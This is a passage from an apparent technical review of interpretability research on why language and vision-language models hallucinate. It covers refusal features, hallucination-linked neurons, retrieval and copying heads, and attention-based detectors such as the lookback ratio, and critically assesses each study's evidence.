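In Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, the best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature is active in ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation or a game announcement with the platforms still "TBA". Since the researchers had excluded refusals, this signal was present in cases where the model went ahead and answered wrongly. (Whether confidence drives abstention more generally is the question that Kumaran and colleagues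 tested by steering.)

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced refusals in much more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They trained a more interpretable replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features. For a given prompt, they computed how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next token, and mapped these contributions in an *attribution graph*. They used the graph to propose a mechanism, then tested it by changing features in the real model.

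They asked about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the prompt was plain text ending in "plays the sport of", Claude continued with pickleball. This is reasonable for a text predictor, since a sport nearly always comes next. When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graph suggests the following mechanism:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
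2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the answer through.

So the assistant refuses unless something stops it, and nothing did when the question was about Batkin. When it was about Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and Claude answered "Basketball".

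Most of the interventions were consistent with this mechanism. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made Claude name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Under this mechanism, activating the "unfamiliar name" features should have made Claude refuse the question about Jordan, but it did not. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

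The same mechanism may explain an error that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer the Karpathy question too.

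Claude apparently recognised the name, which switched off the refusal, and then had to produce some title. The features explain why it answered but not why it chose that title, although a famous deep learning paper is a sensible guess for a deep learning researcher. DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday could have a similar origin, since his name appears on many papers and his birthday probably doesn't, but this is speculation about a different model.

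Lindsey and colleagues doubt that this amounts to real self-knowledge. Claude may be making a plausible guess about what it is likely to know, based on how familiar the name is. The Karpathy case supports this doubt, because a check for the fact itself should have shown that Claude didn't know it. Familiarity is a decent substitute for such a check, since models usually know more about famous people, but it fails on obscure questions about them. Ferrando and colleagues' labels have the same limit, because an entity counts as known if the model answers two questions about it correctly, whatever else the model gets wrong about it.

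These are also selected cases. The researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What the graphs leave out

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, explains that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. The researchers run the model once, record every attention weight, and hold those weights constant while they trace the features. The graph can then show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first one.

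For some prompts, this leaves out the whole explanation. When Claude is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph shows that "B" in the answer came from "B" in the question. Attention picked out option B, so the graph doesn't show how Claude knew the year. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

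An attribution graph couldn't show whether Claude's later heads attend less to unfamiliar names, as Gemma's do. The Haiku study is therefore not evidence for or against a role for attention in recognising names.

Two other gaps limit this account of the refusal mechanism. First, the graphs normally include only active features, but a hallucination may happen because a "can't answer" feature is inactive. The researchers found the relevant features by comparing prompts about Jordan and Batkin, which works only if one already suspects what to compare. Second, the replacement features reproduce the original model imperfectly. On test prompts that a smaller, 18-layer model got right without being very confident, the largest set of replacement features produced the same next token as the model only half the time. The graphs account for the difference with error terms that nobody can interpret.

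### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to fill the attention gap. If the hidden states of two tokens are both sums of features, a head's matching score for the two is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\bigl(u_i^{T}\,W_{QK}\,v_j\bigr) + \text{remainder}$$

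The $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the strengths and directions of the features at the token that attends, and the $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those at the token it attends to. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and the remainder holds constants and reconstruction errors. For example, using invented numbers, if a "yellow" feature has strength 2, a "banana" feature has strength 3 and $W_{QK}$ gives their directions a value of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Sorting the pairs by their contributions shows which ones made the head attend.

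For the war question, the method showed that certain heads attend to tokens carrying a "correct answer" feature, which the graphs had not shown. Moving that feature to another option changed Claude's choice.

Another case, closer to truthfulness, is how Claude answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others when they don't. They call these *concordance* and *discordance* heads. They had expected Claude to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear sign of this. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in the input to the heads' queries shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from yes to no. Scaling the output of a single head could also change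 the answer. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

This is good causal evidence that attention weights can encode a judgement of whether a statement is true, at least for a few simple statements in one model. If the heads detect only whether two things go together, they might well classify a false statement such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, because its parts are closely associated. The published examples don't test this.

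Because tokens compete for attention, a full explanation of where a head attends must also cover why it did not attend elsewhere, and with this method the researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. They also don't return to the "can't answer" features, so attention's role in Claude's refusals remains unexplained. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) offers another method for finding the features that make heads attend to particular tokens.

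### Neurons that predict hallucination

Other researchers look for hallucination in the feed-forward layers rather than in attention. A *neuron* is one of the numbers such a layer computes between its two matrix multiplications.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons whose activity differs between false and true answers. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, and trained a linear probe on these shares, with a penalty on large weights that sets most of them to exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

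Very few remained: about 35 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, for example. These are the probe's accuracies with the same number of random neurons and with the selected ones:

| Model | Share of neurons | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 62.0% → 76.9% | 56.0% → 71.0% | 56.9% → 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 61.7% → 78.4% | 59.4% → 75.5% | 80.9% → 91.1% |
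| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 56.1% → 70.1% | 52.9% → 66.0% | 50.6% → 43.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 61.1% → 81.0% | 52.8% → 69.5% | 57.4% → 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 65.2% → 83.6% | 61.8% → 72.0% | 58.2% → 95.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 68.4% → 82.7% | 66.9% → 74.3% | 69.6% → 96.7% |

The probes were trained only on trivia, so the biomedical results show some transfer. The last column is harder to interpret because the right response to a question about an invented medicine is to decline or object, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing refusals from answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected neurons did worse than random ones.

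Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful instructions. Compliance didn't always rise steadily, and it rose more steeply in the three smaller models. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons promote giving the user an answer, and that hallucination is one result.

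None of these four tests measures how often a model gets an ordinary factual question wrong. The selection also made an effect on these errors harder to find, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength partly to keep trivia performance high when the neurons were suppressed. They also identified the neurons from activity during the answer, so a neuron might be responding to a bad guess already under way rather than causing it.

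The neurons seem to originate in pretraining. Probes trained on the chat models also worked on the matching base models, with AUROCs well above chance for all six. In most models, post-training changed the selected neurons less than other neurons. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' argument that falsehoods begin in pretraining, and with the finding that Gemma's known and unknown features already exist in the base model.

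### Later tests of the neurons

Three studies from 2026 repeated parts of this work. All three detected wrong answers from neurons, but they cast doubt on the idea that a particular small set of them is responsible.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested four models on medical questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.863, and one using 500 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.859. Choosing the neurons carefully helped only with fewer than about 50 neurons, and the advantage was gone by about 300. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' table, where the random sets were as small as the selected ones. The probe results suggest that the signal is spread over many neurons, so almost any few hundred will pick it up.

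*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* gives a statistical reason why the selected set of neurons is somewhat arbitrary. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the probe's penalty tends to keep one and discard the others. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were among the top-ranked ones.

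The studies seem to disagree about how well probes transfer between domains. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained probes in six domains and found an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. One probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* found better transfer, with AUROCs of 0.626 to 0.868, but all three of its datasets consisted of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged moral case or a missed bug. Their result may therefore be better evidence about how much these tasks differ than about false statements of fact.

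The evidence that the neurons cause errors is weak:

- Vaddi and Vaddi switched the neurons off in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, in the wrong direction. Tripling their activity changed it by 0.06 points. Neither effect was statistically significant.
- Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering the selected neurons changed the output about as much as steering random ones. None of their 16 comparisons between targeted steering and the controls was significant.
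- In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, switching off the neurons lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. If these neurons produced false answers, one would expect accuracy to rise.

The drop in accuracy is inconclusive because the scoring counted refusals as wrong. If the neurons promote answering, as Gao and colleagues believe, switching them off could lower the score by causing more refusals. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would test this. The three follow-ups also used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the neurons that Gao and colleagues found in a 70-billion-parameter model are just as interchangeable.

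## How attention to supplied text and images fails

A model that never learned the capital of Australia can still give it if the user supplies an article that names Canberra. If the model answers "Sydney" anyway, missing knowledge can't explain the error, because the answer was in the prompt. Errors like this are easier to study than failures of memory because researchers know which tokens contain the right answer. They can check whether any attention head attended to those tokens, and they can change the article or the question and see how the model's answer changes.

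### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that copy information from a long text into an answer. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. One needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

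By their definition, a head copies a token if the model is writing a token from the needle and that same token in the needle gets more of the head's attention than any other. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which is about optimising these heads, starts from the same scoring method.

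Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1 for copying, the threshold for a *retrieval head*, and 45% to 73% scored zero. The proportions were similar in the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Chat models and long-context models had largely the same retrieval heads as their base models (correlations above 0.8), so these heads seem to form in pretraining.

When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest heads off, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With more of them off, it produced a fluent but false answer, such as going to the beach. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads reduced Mistral's score by up to 23.1%, while switching off random heads made no significant difference.

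Mistral barely needed these heads to answer general-knowledge and maths questions directly, presumably because it relied on knowledge in its feed-forward layers. It did need them to reason step by step, since it then had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

The cause of errors is less clear when no heads have been switched off. When a model extracted the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the text. When it made up an answer, the heads attended mostly to the first token, which is an attention sink. The heads may have found nothing to copy, or an earlier layer may have represented the question badly, leaving working heads with nothing to match. The ablations show that a model needs these heads to copy, but not that their failure explains ordinary errors. The retrieval score counts only literal copying, so a head that helps the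 model paraphrase could score zero.

### Losing information after attending to it

Attending to the right passage doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. They analysed Llama-2 7B's responses in RAGTruth, the dataset on which Dubanowska and colleagues later tested detectors, using two scores:

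- The *external context score* measures how closely the answer resembles the text a head attended to. For each token the model writes, take the 10% of the supplied tokens that get the most attention from the head, and average their final hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's final hidden state.
- The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. Apply the logit lens to the hidden state just before and just after the layer, then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$:

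$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

If a layer changes the prediction from 80% "Canberra" and 20% "Sydney" to the reverse, the divergence is 0.19. The opposite change, from 80% "Sydney" to 80% "Canberra", also gives 0.19. So a high score shows that the layer changed the prediction a lot, but not that it added something false, or even that what it added came from memory.

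The average external context score was higher in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. The difference tended to be larger for *copying heads*, whose weights make the model more likely to write whatever token they attend to. In the later feed-forward layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model hallucinates when it retains too little of the copied information and its later feed-forward layers add too much parametric knowledge.

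A head can have a low external context score because it attended to the wrong passage, or because it attended to the right one and the answer departed from it anyway. To find out which was more common, the researchers took hallucinated responses and identified the passage that got the most attention while the model was writing the false part. They then asked GPT-4o whether this passage was the one the response conflicted with. It was in 77.5% of cases. So attention usually found the right place and the model lost the information afterwards, possibly because other heads suppressed it. If this is right, a detector that only checks where the model attends would miss most of these errors. (The lookback ratio, which compares attention to the supplied text with attention to the model's own output, is a detector of roughly this kind.)

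The researchers also intervened on the parts they suspected, replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and, separately, multiplying the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses significantly more than the same changes to neighbouring heads or layers did. This shows that truthful responses depend on these parts. It is weaker evidence about what causes hallucinations, because damaging parts that truthful responses need would disrupt those responses even if hallucinations had a different cause.

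Their repair is closer to the right test. While the model writes, the repair computes a risk score from the two measures. When the risk is high, it amplifies the copying heads and weakens the late feed-forward layers. GPT-4o judged the resulting responses more truthful, but we can't tell which part matters because the repair changes both at once.

The correlations may also partly reflect differences between tasks. Hallucination in RAGTruth is much more common in data-to-text responses, and turning structured data into prose might produce unusual scores whether or not the model hallucinates. ReDeEP detected this model's hallucinations only slightly better than Dubanowska and colleagues' rule of flagging every data-to-text task. It did better on a second dataset, with an AUROC of 0.79.

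### Misreporting a value in the prompt

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes models that carry out a procedure correctly and then misreport the result. In one example, a model counts the Rs in "strawberry" by listing the letters and keeping a running count. When the working gets long, the running count stays correct, but the model gives 6 or 8 as its final answer.

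Their main experiments are simpler because the prompt states the value and the model doesn't have to compute anything. A prompt might set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then ask for KEY1. To make this harder, the filler mentions the wrong value another 12 times. There are about 50 possible values, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

With 256 tokens of filler, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly only 11% of the time. In 65% of its errors, it gave one of the other possible values, which Karim and colleagues call a binding error. In the rest, it wrote something that wasn't a possible value, which they call a gating error. They report that most errors are binding errors when the task is hard, but this depends on the filler. When the filler was a single repeated token, 79% of Qwen's errors at 256 tokens were gating errors, and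 at 1,024 tokens all of them were.

When the model made a binding error, the network often still contained the right value. In a separate run with 256 tokens of filler, a probe on Qwen's final layer identified the right value in 74% of these cases, falling to 39% with 512 tokens. A probe on a middle layer identified it in only 8% even at the shorter distance, so the value seems to become readable at the point of answering only in later layers.

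To see which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers paired each failing prompt with one the model could handle, which had the same keys and values but random filler. They then patched outputs from the successful run into the failing one. Patching a single late attention layer restored up to 18% of the lost preference for the right value in the instruction-tuned Qwen, 23% in Llama 3.2 3B and 36% in Gemma 2 2B. Patching the last feed-forward layer moved the preference about 20% in the wrong direction in Qwen and Gemma, and slightly in the right direction in Llama.

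Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention layers restore the right value and late feed-forward layers corrupt it. The first claim is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. They replaced the failing run's feed-forward output with the successful run's. If the failing run's output had caused the error, this should have helped, but it made things worse in two of the three models. The results suggest instead that the error had reached the late attention layers' output.

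Individual heads can also have opposite effects. In Gemma, ablating one head in layer 25 moved the model towards the right value, while ablating another in layer 22 moved it away.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the right value every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This method requires knowing in advance which value the user will ask for. The researchers designed control tests that restate an irrelevant or wrong value, but report no results from them. The gains were also uneven in a more natural task based on notes. With 2,048 tokens of filler, restating the value raised Llama 3.1 8B from 43% to 60% and Gemma 2 9B from 82% to 100%.

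### Tables and graphs

A language model receives a table or graph as a string of text, which hides some of its structure. An entry in a film database, for example, might become "Conspiracy release_year 2001". Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, gave Llama-2 7B 5,000 questions about films, each with a set of such statements that included the answer. They computed two measures for each response:

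- *Structural shortcut reliance* is the share of attention that goes to the statements directly linking the question to the answer, minus the share that goes to everything else.
- *Semantic alignment* is the cosine similarity between the hidden state of each answer token and the supplied statement closest to it, averaged over the answer.

On average, wrong answers had higher shortcut reliance and lower alignment than correct ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but with 5,000 answers even small differences can be. Correctness correlated only weakly with shortcut reliance (−0.05) and alignment (0.15), so alignment accounts for about 2% of the variation in correctness and shortcut reliance for almost none.

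Splitting both measures at their medians makes the pattern clearer. With broad attention and strong alignment, the model hallucinated in 5.0% of its answers. With weak alignment, the rate was 22.2% when attention was broad and 10.9% when it was concentrated on the linking statements. So when alignment was weak, the supposed shortcut of concentrating attention on those statements went with fewer errors. This makes sense because each question needs only one fact, and the model should attend to the statement that contains it.

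Li and colleagues also tested tables and multi-step questions. They found that the role of attention varied with the task, whereas weak alignment was consistently associated with hallucination. They attribute weak alignment to feed-forward layers that rely on memorised knowledge, but they measure it in a hidden state near the end of the network, which also contains everything the attention heads have added. Weak alignment could therefore come from a failure in either the feed-forward layers or the attention heads, and the researchers didn't change either part to find out which.

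### Objects that aren't in the picture

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and processes them together with the text. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model, uses 576 tokens per image. The same attention heads can attend to the image, the user's question and the description generated so far, and researchers can see how the heads divide attention among the three.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA describe 1,500 photographs and marked every object it mentioned that wasn't in the photograph's labels. They then switched off one component at a time and measured how much the probability of each false word fell:

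$$I_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{false words } y}\bigl[P(y) - P_{\text{without } c}(y)\bigr]$$

Here $c$ is the component and $m$ is the number of false words. This is a form of mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each part of a system. Attention layers had about 3.5 times as much influence as feed-forward layers, despite having half as many parameters.

That comparison alone doesn't show that attention causes hallucination. Switching off an attention layer probably makes true words less likely too, and the comparison between layers doesn't correct for this. The researchers did correct for it when they ranked individual heads, by subtracting each head's effect on true words from its effect on false ones. The top heads, which they called "hallucination heads", gave 4.75 times as much attention to text as to the image. For the heads at the bottom of the ranking,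 the ratio was 1.35.

The text includes the model's own description so far, which may explain the errors. After listing several cars on a city street, LLaVA added a bicycle that wasn't there, as someone continuing the description without seeing the picture might. This tendency probably comes from Vicuna, the language model that LLaVA is built on. LLaVA's top hallucination head distributed its attention over the written description much as the same head does in Vicuna (cosine similarity 0.84, compared with 0.63 for the top non-hallucination head).

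Yang and colleagues then changed the attention weights, which inference-time intervention does not do. Reducing the hallucination heads' attention to text lowered the share of false objects, and doing the same to random heads was less effective. Increasing attention to the image didn't help. Removing all attention to text made the writing worse, so their final method removes it only when more than a set share of a hallucination head's attention is on text (40% for LLaVA).

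| Model | Descriptions with a false object | False objects among all objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 51.8% → 29.6% | 13.3% → 8.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 40.6% → 35.2% | 13.7% → 11.7% |

LLaVA's score on a broader test of visual abilities rose from 31.4 to 34.3, so the method doesn't seem to work by damaging the model. The much smaller improvement in MiniGPT-4 suggests that these heads matter more in some models than in others.

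### Heads that copy a false count

Sometimes the misleading text comes from the user. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) first asked three models with about 7 billion parameters each how many objects were in a picture. When a model counted correctly, they asked it to describe more objects than the picture showed, such as four waterlilies when there were three.

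When an image showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. When it showed more than four, they repeated the false number in the prompt up to 80–90% of the time, even when it was absurd. One response described 59 cats in a picture of nine. The models tended to follow the prompt more when they had been less sure of their own count, though the correlation was weak in LLaVA-OneVision (0.1, compared with 0.37 in Qwen2-VL and 0.46 in Janus-Pro).

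The researchers replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and recorded how often the answer switched from the false count to the true one. They then ablated the best heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Model | False count, no ablation | False count, random heads ablated | False count, chosen heads ablated | True count, no ablation | True count, chosen heads ablated |
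|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Three heads in Qwen2-VL were evidently enough to determine the outcome in most of these cases. The ablation did not harm counting, since accuracy on the plain counting question changed by no more than about a point in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and rose by more than four points in LLaVA-OneVision.

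Ablating the same heads also helped with colours, which is a better test because the researchers had chosen the heads using counting alone. LLaVA-OneVision accepted a false colour, as in "Describe the purple banana", 99% of the time before ablation and 5% of the time afterwards. The rate fell from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

Many of the chosen heads are in the first layer. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL process images differently but use the same language model, and they have the same top two heads and half of their top ten in common. The copying therefore seems to come from the language model rather than from the parts that handle images.

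Rudman and colleagues found no consistent pattern in where these heads attend, so nobody could have identified them from attention weights, even though ablating them changes the answer. The ablation also increased attention to the image elsewhere in the network, by up to 12 percentage points in the most affected layer of LLaVA-OneVision. Someone who saw only that increase might think that weak attention to the image had caused the error, but the weak attention was at least partly a result of what the first layers had done.

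### Heads that drive the error and heads that resist it

In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions that assume something the image contradicts. A question might ask about the dog on a sofa when the picture shows a cat. The researchers looked for attention heads that cause hallucinations on such questions and for heads that make them less likely.

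For each image $I$, they ran the model with the misleading question and with a neutral one. They measured the model's preference for the false answer $y_h$ over the true answer $y_f$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(y_h \mid I, \text{question}) - \log p(y_f \mid I, \text{question})$$

They then repeated the misleading run with one head's output patched in from the neutral run, and recorded how much $\mathcal{L}$ fell. Suppose the false answer has a probability of 60% and the true one 30%, so $\mathcal{L}$ is 0.69. If patching a head changes these to 50% and 40%, $\mathcal{L}$ drops to 0.22 and the head scores 0.47. A positive score means the head's unpatched output pushes the model toward the false answer, and a negative score means it pushes the model toward the true one.

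All five models had both driving and resisting heads, mainly in the middle and later layers. On average, the driving effects added up to 1.51 times the resisting effects. The resisting effects were more concentrated, with the top five heads accounting for 27% of the total, compared with 14% for the driving effects.

Patching one head at a time measures a small change in probability, so Jiang and colleagues also ablated groups of heads while the models wrote full answers to new questions. Ablating the driving heads reduced hallucination in all five models, ablating the resisting heads increased it, and ablating random heads made little difference. The table gives hallucination rates before and after ablation of the driving heads. The researchers chose these heads using only questions about absent objects, so the other three columns show how well the effect transfers.

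| Model | Absent object | Wrong attribute | Wrong relation | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% → 22.5% | 55.4% → 48.4% | 56.9% → 47.4% | 64.0% → 48.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% → 25.9% | 55.7% → 44.3% | 58.8% → 55.5% | 44.6% → 39.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% → 22.4% | 65.4% → 33.0% | 67.7% → 47.7% | 94.8% → 76.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% → 42.9% | 84.9% → 59.1% | 80.3% → 62.3% | 94.0% → 75.6% |
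| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% → 66.1% | 94.3% → 77.4% | 92.5% → 79.5% | 99.2% → 95.0% |

The effect of ablation transfers to every kind of conflict, but most of the hallucinations remain. Ablation removed only 15–22% of the errors about absent objects in the two Qwen models, which made the fewest such errors. Either other heads or feed-forward layers must cause the rest, or the remaining heads must compensate for the ablated ones.

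The driving heads are also useful. The researchers trained a probe on the resisting heads to detect conflicts, and ablated the driving heads only when the probe detected one. On questions without a conflict, accuracy stayed within two points of normal in three models but fell by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA-7B. Either the probe detected conflicts that weren't there or these models use the same heads for ordinary questions.

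### Attending to the right part of an image and misreading it

Several methods for reducing visual hallucination assume that models pay too little attention to the image. In *Beyond Attention Imbalance*, Lu, Suo and colleagues (2026) tested one that combines increased attention to the image with contrastive decoding, which runs the model a second time under conditions that make hallucination more likely, then steers the answer away from that run's output. Most of the improvement came from contrastive decoding. Increasing attention alone did little and sometimes made the answers worse. Yang and colleagues had also tried increasing attention, without success.

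In some of the errors that Lu and colleagues examined, LLaVA attended to the right place but misidentified what was there. When they asked about a bench and then about a chair, it attended to the bench's location both times. They think the model loses fine detail when attention heads average the value vectors, much as averaging neighbouring pixels blurs a photograph. In other errors, the model kept attending to an irrelevant patch of the image. Increasing attention to the whole image wouldn't fix either problem.

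Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, compared the text leading up to false and true objects in descriptions of 5,000 photographs. Before a false object, the model attended less to the image in the early layers but more in the middle and later ones, and its attention was more spread out. This can still be consistent with the 4.75 ratio for hallucination heads, because Yang and colleagues compared different heads, whereas Hu and colleagues compared false objects with true ones, averaging over all heads. A few heads could favour text while the rest attended more to the image.

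Position in the description could also explain part of Hu and colleagues' result. Attention changes as a description gets longer, whether or not the description is accurate. Hu and colleagues discarded true objects that came after a false one in the same description, so their true examples probably came from earlier in the text on average.

### Why these results may not apply to recalled facts

The ablation and patching studies with images are some of the best evidence that attention heads cause hallucinations. Unlike Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who studied recalled facts, these researchers changed the heads, compared the results with those from changing random heads, and found effects on tasks they hadn't used to choose the heads. Rudman and colleagues also knew that each model could count the objects, because it had just done so. Jiang and colleagues kept the image the same and changed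 only the question, so any difference between the two runs had to come from the wording.

Such a clean comparison is hard to set up for a recalled fact. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, researchers can't be sure that it has stored the right answer in a usable form. They also have no otherwise identical prompt that lacks the cause of the error. Yu and colleagues therefore had to rely on random noise, whose effects are harder to interpret.

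The tasks themselves also favour an explanation based on attention. When a prompt mentions four waterlilies, it already contains the wrong answer, and the model just has to copy it. Only attention can carry that answer from the prompt to the output, so some head has to be involved. The prompt "The capital of Australia is" doesn't contain the word "Sydney", which may come from a feed-forward layer instead. Rudman and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues searched only attention heads, so they couldn't have found a feed-forward cause even in their own tasks. Retrieval heads, the clearest case of heads that a model needs for reading, mattered little when Mistral answered directly from memory.

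The results are most likely to carry over to questions that contain a false premise, such as "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?", because there too the wrong answer is in the prompt. The heads that copied false counts seem to be in the language model, so a natural next step would be to ablate them in a text-only test. These heads may not be the whole cause, since Gao and colleagues found that amplifying certain neurons in the feed-forward layers also made models more likely to accept a false premise.

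## Detecting hallucination from attention patterns

The attention weights of one head over a whole text form a square table called an *attention map*. Each row shows how one token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 maps for every answer. Several detectors use these maps to predict whether the answer is false or unsupported. These detectors need the attention weights, which only open models make available, but they don't need repeated sampling or an outside source of facts.

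### From an attention map to a score

An attention map of a long text has millions of entries, so each method first reduces it to a few numbers. The invented map below shows how. Tokens 0 and 1 are the supplied text, and tokens 2 and 3 are the model's answer so far.

| | Attention to 0 | Attention to 1 | Attention to 2 | Attention to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| From token 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | – |
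| From token 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| From token 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that a model is more likely to make unsupported claims when it attends to its own writing instead of the supplied text. Their *lookback ratio* compares the average attention weight on the supplied tokens with the average weight on the newly written ones:

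$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{context}}}{\bar A_{\text{context}} + \bar A_{\text{new}}}$$

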